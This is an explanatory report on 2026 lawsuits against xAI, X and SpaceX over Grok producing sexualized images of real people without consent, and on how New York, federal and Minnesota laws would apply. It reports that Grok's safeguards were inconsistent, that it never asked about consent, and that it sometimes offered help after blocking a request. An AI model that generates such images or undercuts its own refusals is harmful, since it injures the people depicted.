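Virginia and Oregon sued ten months after the international uproar over Grok, according to Barmann's *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026). Tribuna's *Demandan a SpaceX en Estados Unidos por el uso de Grok* (2026) reports that the states filed separate but similar cases under their consumer protection laws, and that Reuters called them the first actions by state governments against the company on this issue. Both states want stronger controls, fines and the return of profits, and Virginia also wants refunds for people affected.

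Virginia alleges that Grok could turn a single photograph into a realistic nude or sexual scene without the person's consent. The allegation goes further than the Reuters and Guardian tests, neither of which produced full nudity. If Virginia proves it, Grok's limit on nudity failed, as did its limits on milder sexualized pictures.

The most important new evidence comes from Virginia's investigators, who tested Grok before the state sued. According to Tribuna's summary of WIRED's reporting, they found its barriers inconsistent and ineffective. They reported that Grok never asked whether the person in the photograph had consented, and that it sometimes helped them after blocking a request. The failure to ask about consent supports the suspicion that Menin's own consent made no difference to what Grok did.

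The second point resembles what the Guardian's reporter saw when Grok refused one picture and then offered a milder one. It also weakens the company's defense that users had worked to get around its safeguards, because a user who accepts the tool's help does little of that work.

The attorneys general say these tests disprove what the company told the New York City Council about strict controls. Whether they do depends partly on when the investigators ran them, since tests that predate the August editor would be weak evidence about the controls in October. Tribuna does not report the dates of the tests or the number of attempts or failures. The investigators will probably have to produce such records if the case reaches trial, which makes their claims more credible than an anonymous tester's. However, they were working for an office that was deciding whether to sue.

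Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, argues that Grok's lack of filters was a selling point rather than a bug. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) describes both attorneys general as Democrats, and they may also see a political benefit in suing Musk. SpaceX's disclosure to investors supports Rayfield's claim that Grok had a mode with weaker filters. The states still have to connect that mode with photographs of real people, because a mode that reliably restricted nudity to invented adults would not match the product they describe.

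Virginia also alleges that, after the safeguards failed, thousands of the company's reports to the national center that handles child exploitation were incomplete, and that this made action impossible in 90% of cases. The allegation concerns children, not adults like Menin, but it casts doubt on how well the company can rely on reporting and punishing users when its technical controls fail.

New Mexico's suit of December 1 names Musk personally as well as xAI, X and SpaceX. Vikram (2026), in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself*, reports that the 83-page complaint alleges that Grok made dozens of pornographic and sexualized images of adults and children from the state without their consent. Public estimates run to millions of images, but these dozens may be more useful in court. If the state has identified the people in them, it can compare each image with its original and ask whether the person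 consented, which researchers who counted images on X could not do.

The state also alleges that a single public reply asking for revealing clothing was enough for Grok to post a realistic nude image of a person of any age. Baltimore made a similar claim about partial nudity. If they are right, Grok did not reliably distinguish revealing clothing from nudity, although the company's public explanations depended on that distinction.

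According to Vikram, New Mexico claims that the companies ignored years of warnings, including some from staff. Kim makes a related claim in a lawsuit but says that Musk wanted the company to follow the law, which could help Musk defend himself in the case against him personally. Internal messages would be better evidence than either complaint. Plaintiffs in American courts can usually demand relevant documents from a defendant before trial, so these suits could eventually reveal the refusal rates and test results that SpaceXAI has not published.

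### Decisions so far

None of the reports on these cases describes a ruling that Grok's design broke the law. Some of the cases may have had further developments since the latest report, so the dates in the table are important.

| Case | Latest reported position | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | Pending; the claims are untested | June to October 2026 |
| Asato | In dispute; she wants an order for permanent safeguards | July to October 2026 |
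| St. Clair | The parties disagree over whether Texas is the proper venue | January 2026 |
| San José plaintiffs | They may use pseudonyms; the judge has yet to rule on a pause | July 2026 or later |
| Baltimore | The city has filed its complaint | March 2026 |
| Virginia and Oregon | The courts had not yet accepted the papers on the morning of the announcement | November 2026 |
| New Mexico | The state has filed its complaint in Santa Fe | December 2026 |

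SpaceX did not immediately respond to questions about the Virginia and Oregon suits. The company has also sued to block a Minnesota law on tools that make such images, according to National Memo's *Musk Fighting To Protect AI Apps (Such As Grok)* (2026).

Regulators' investigations are not findings either. Nolan reports that on January 26 the European Commission said it would assess whether people in the EU had seen manipulated sexually explicit images from Grok. It warned that it might impose interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes. A breach of the EU's Digital Services Act could bring a fine of up to 6% of the company's global annual revenue. In July or later, KQED still described the European regulators' work as investigations.

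In March, the Amsterdam court issued an interim order against digitally undressing Dutch residents without their consent. The order carries less weight than a judgment after a full trial, but the judge had heard the companies describe their safeguards and was not persuaded that they were enough.

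## Which laws would cover images like these

Menin made her images herself, so they don't directly test laws that depend on consent. If a stranger had uploaded her official headshot and had Grok produce the same images without asking her, whether anyone broke a law would depend mainly on whether the images showed nudity and whether the stranger published them. Publication depends partly on the tool, because the Grok account on X replies in public, while a picture made in the app can stay private.

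### Introduction 504

Introduction 504, Council Member Nantasha M. Williams's pending City Council bill, would cover elected officials such as Menin, as well as candidates. They could tell the owner of a generative AI system in writing that they do not authorize it to produce manipulated audio, photos or videos with their likeness, and the owner would then have to stop users from making such media. According to intro.nyc's *Prohibiting the unauthorized depiction of public officials by artificial intelligence* (2026), a violation would be a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $2,500 per depiction, and the official could ask a court to prohibit the use of their image.

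The summary does not list nudity or publication as a condition, so if Menin had sent her notice beforehand, the bill would apply to the stranger's picture even if it showed her clothed and was never published. SpaceXAI would be liable, not the stranger. The bill exempts media processed by a third party that the owner does not control, which could matter because other companies offer Grok Imagine through their own services.

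The bill would not cover people who neither hold nor seek elected office. Ashley St. Clair, the San José plaintiffs and members of Menin's staff could not send a notice under it.

It also covers far more than sexual pictures, including satire and campaign videos, which may make it hard to defend in court. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a court had blocked California's law on election deepfakes on free-speech grounds, while Minnesota's had so far survived a challenge. A law that protects only politicians, and from all unauthorized depictions, would probably face a similar lawsuit.

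The bill dates from January 29, 2026, and is "laid over" in the Committee of the Whole, meaning the committee has put off a vote. The committee rarely meets, so it probably considered the bill at the October 5 hearing. Another Council bill, Introduction 2605, deals with rewards for whistleblowers, not images.

### New York's law and the Take It Down Act

New York State's main criminal law on such images is section 245.15 of the Penal Law, which legislators extended in 2023 to digitally created or altered images. It covers an image of an identifiable person who is engaging in sexual conduct with someone else or has an intimate part exposed, meaning the naked genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple. Sharing such an image is a class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to 364 days in jail, if the person sharing it intended to harm the subject's emotional, financial or physical welfare and knew,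 or had reason to know, that she did not consent to the sharing.

To convict the stranger, a prosecutor would have to prove that the picture showed Menin nude, that he shared it, and that he meant to harm her. A user could argue in his defense that he posted it as a joke. Convicting SpaceXAI or X would be harder still, because the prosecutor would have to show that a company intended harm through an automated reply. Section 52-c of New York's Civil Rights Law also lets people sue over digitally made sexually explicit material, but only if it shows nudity or sexual conduct and someone disclosed it.

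The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 is somewhat broader. It criminalizes knowingly publishing a "digital forgery" online, meaning an intimate image that was made or altered by AI or other software and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The image must show the person's uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, sexually explicit conduct, or sexual fluids on or from the person's body. The law therefore covers some pictures without nudity, but it would not cover a picture of Menin standing in her underwear.

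The maximum sentence for a forgery of an adult is two years in prison. The prosecutor must show that the subject did not consent and that the publisher either intended harm or caused it, so claiming it was a joke is a weaker defense than under New York's law. The Act excludes depictions that are a matter of public concern. The stranger might invoke this exclusion because Menin is a politician, but her office alone is unlikely to make a fake nude a matter of public concern.

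Separately, a platform that hosts users' posts must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties. The duty took effect on May 19, 2026, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)*. This deadline is probably why xAI published its 48-hour reporting procedure that month.

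If the stranger published a nude picture of Menin on X, she could therefore get it removed, and he could go to prison. If he published a picture of her in underwear, X would have no duty under the Act to remove it. If he kept either picture on his phone, the Act would not apply unless he threatened to publish a nude one. The Act does not generally ban access to tools that can make such images (Handley, 2026, *Grok queda en el centro de una batalla legal*).

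### Minnesota's law against the tools

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* regulates nudification tools. It bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting a user "nudify" an image, or doing it for the user. Nudifying means altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person did not. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to the identifiable person. The law also bans advertising such a service, but it exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user.

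The definition of an intimate part comes from an older criminal statute. *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (Minnesota Legislature, 2025) lists the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. Unlike New York's law, the list does not use the word "naked", so the ban could cover a picture of someone in underwear. A headshot shows none of the listed parts, so a realistic picture of Menin in underwear would add several.

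The state accepts this reading, at least in part. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the ban does not affect a photograph of a competitive swimmer in a Speedo, but does cover a tool that puts a fully clothed person into one. It argues that the difference is whether the person chose to appear that way.

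The scope of the definition is still unclear. If it covered every clothed body, Grok would "nudify" Menin by extending her headshot into a full-length picture of her in a winter coat, which the legislators surely did not intend. A court would have to decide how little clothing brings an image under the definition, and the state's lawyers suggest asking the Minnesota Supreme Court to interpret it if the meaning remains unclear.

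Minnesota's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, 200 times the maximum fine in Introduction 504. The person in the image can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. Menin would have trouble suing under this law because either she or the defendant would have to live in Minnesota.

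The Minnesota law applies even if the image is never published and the person depicted consented to it. If a Minnesotan in Menin's position had used Grok to make a realistic nude picture of herself, SpaceXAI could have been liable. The company's best defense of Menin's demonstration, that she agreed to the picture, would therefore fail in Minnesota.

### The free-speech challenge

The law took effect on August 1, but a federal appeals court put it on hold on October 2, before SpaceXAI testified in New York on October 16. The company, which is still named xAI in the court papers, had sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27. It argues that the ban violates the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech.

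In its complaint, xAI does not dispute that Minnesota may act against people who spread fake intimate images without consent. It objects that the ban also covers pictures the subject approved or made, and that it does not protect companies whose good-faith filters some users evade, Handley reports. xAI also says the definition of an intimate part is too broad, because people routinely show some of those parts in public. It further objects, in a passage quoted in the state's memorandum, that the law has no exceptions for political, journalistic, artistic or medical images. One of xAI's examples is a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman.

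Minnesota's main answer is that an image tool is not speech. The state argues that Grok's users may be expressing something, but xAI only supplies a product, and the state can regulate what a product does. Its lawyers add that xAI can't claim to defend its users' rights, because xAI's own policy forbids users to nudify real people and the company has sued some who did.

The argument about the tool is open to doubt because deciding whether Grok has broken the law requires checking which body parts the picture shows, and that makes the ban look like a rule about content. If the courts see it that way, they will apply their most demanding test, and the state will have to show that no less restrictive law would work as well.

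The state makes a stronger case when it explains why laws against sharing are not enough. Its lawyers argue that the injury to a person's dignity occurs when the tool makes the image, and they compare laws against sharing to setting out buckets under a leak. Those laws also depend on someone finding the image and, for criminal charges, identifying the user. According to testimony to the legislature, more than half of victims do not know who made their images. If the stranger kept Menin's picture on his phone, she might never learn that it existed, so she could not ask anyone to remove it.

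On consent, the state replies that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That argument works reasonably well for nudes, but less well for someone who uploads a portrait to see how a swimsuit would look on her. On satire, the state says the ban covers only images realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. That would exempt a cartoonish picture of a shirtless strongman, but a realistic one might still be unlawful, because the statute refers to the breast "of a human being", not only of a woman.

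xAI's complaint about liability for filters that fail is stronger than the state allows. OpenAI's published tests show that even a company with several layers of safeguards lets some forbidden images through. If users made a million attempts to nudify someone and Grok wrongly complied with one in a thousand, the maximum penalties would come to $500 million. But xAI can reduce this risk by switching off the feature, and the state's lawyers cite a declaration from the company that it can do so selectively. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the company had already changed Grok in the state before the September ruling.

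The courts have not yet decided the free speech dispute. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on July 31 and again on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. He wrote that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). But he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He also declined to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026).

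The US Justice Department sided with xAI in August, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, then granted the injunction that Frank had refused. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) describes the order as a single sentence without reasons, so it does not show which argument persuaded the judges. They may have seen some merit in xAI's appeal, since courts weigh the chance of success when they consider such a request.

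MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI said in that appeal that Grok Imagine had "rigorous protections" against nudified or sexualized images of real people. Because the company included sexualized images, its claim covered pictures like Menin's even if they showed no nudity. It was making that claim shortly before she questioned Castillo Madrid.

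### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act, a federal bill, would strengthen victims' right to sue individuals. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, or requested and received it without her consent. The defendant must have known she did not consent or recklessly ignored that possibility. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and she would have ten years from discovering it to sue.

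Menin could therefore sue the stranger over a nude picture he never published, if she found out about it. Suing SpaceXAI would be harder, because she would have to show that the company knowingly made the picture or did something else the bill covers. A picture of her in underwear would probably not be explicit enough to sue over.

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on January 13, 2026, but it has stalled in the House, where supporters were still asking for a vote in mid-November, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. Fight for the Future warns on its campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before it breaks in December.

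### Sexualized images without nudity

The table shows how each law or bill would apply to a realistic picture of Menin that a stranger made without her consent. The Minnesota entry assumes that the law is in force and the case falls within the state's jurisdiction.

| Law or bill | Nude, published | Nude, private | Underwear, published | Underwear, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction 504 (not passed) | Yes, after notice | Yes, after notice | Yes, after notice | Yes, after notice |
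| New York Penal Law | Yes, with intent to harm | No | No | No |
| Take It Down Act | Yes | No | No | No |
| Minnesota's law (on hold) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| DEFIANCE Act (not passed) | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

The two laws prosecutors can use now, New York's and the Take It Down Act, apply only to the first column. No account describes Menin's picture as nude, so a stranger who made the same picture might not have broken either law, even by posting it on X. The same is true of many of the pictures Reuters obtained, which also stopped short of full nudity. Other laws, such as harassment or defamation laws, might apply to a published picture, depending on what the stranger did with it. The consumer protection suits against the company could also help, because they are based partly on the company's promises to the public.

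A legislator who wants to close this gap has to define a sexualized image without relying on nudity. Minnesota's law probably does this with a test based on what the tool added to the original photograph, but xAI is challenging the breadth of that test in court. A narrower law could exempt pictures the subject approved and cover only changes that a reasonable person would consider sexual. Courts would then have to decide whether a particular swimsuit picture was sexual, which researchers counting Grok's images have already defined in different ways.
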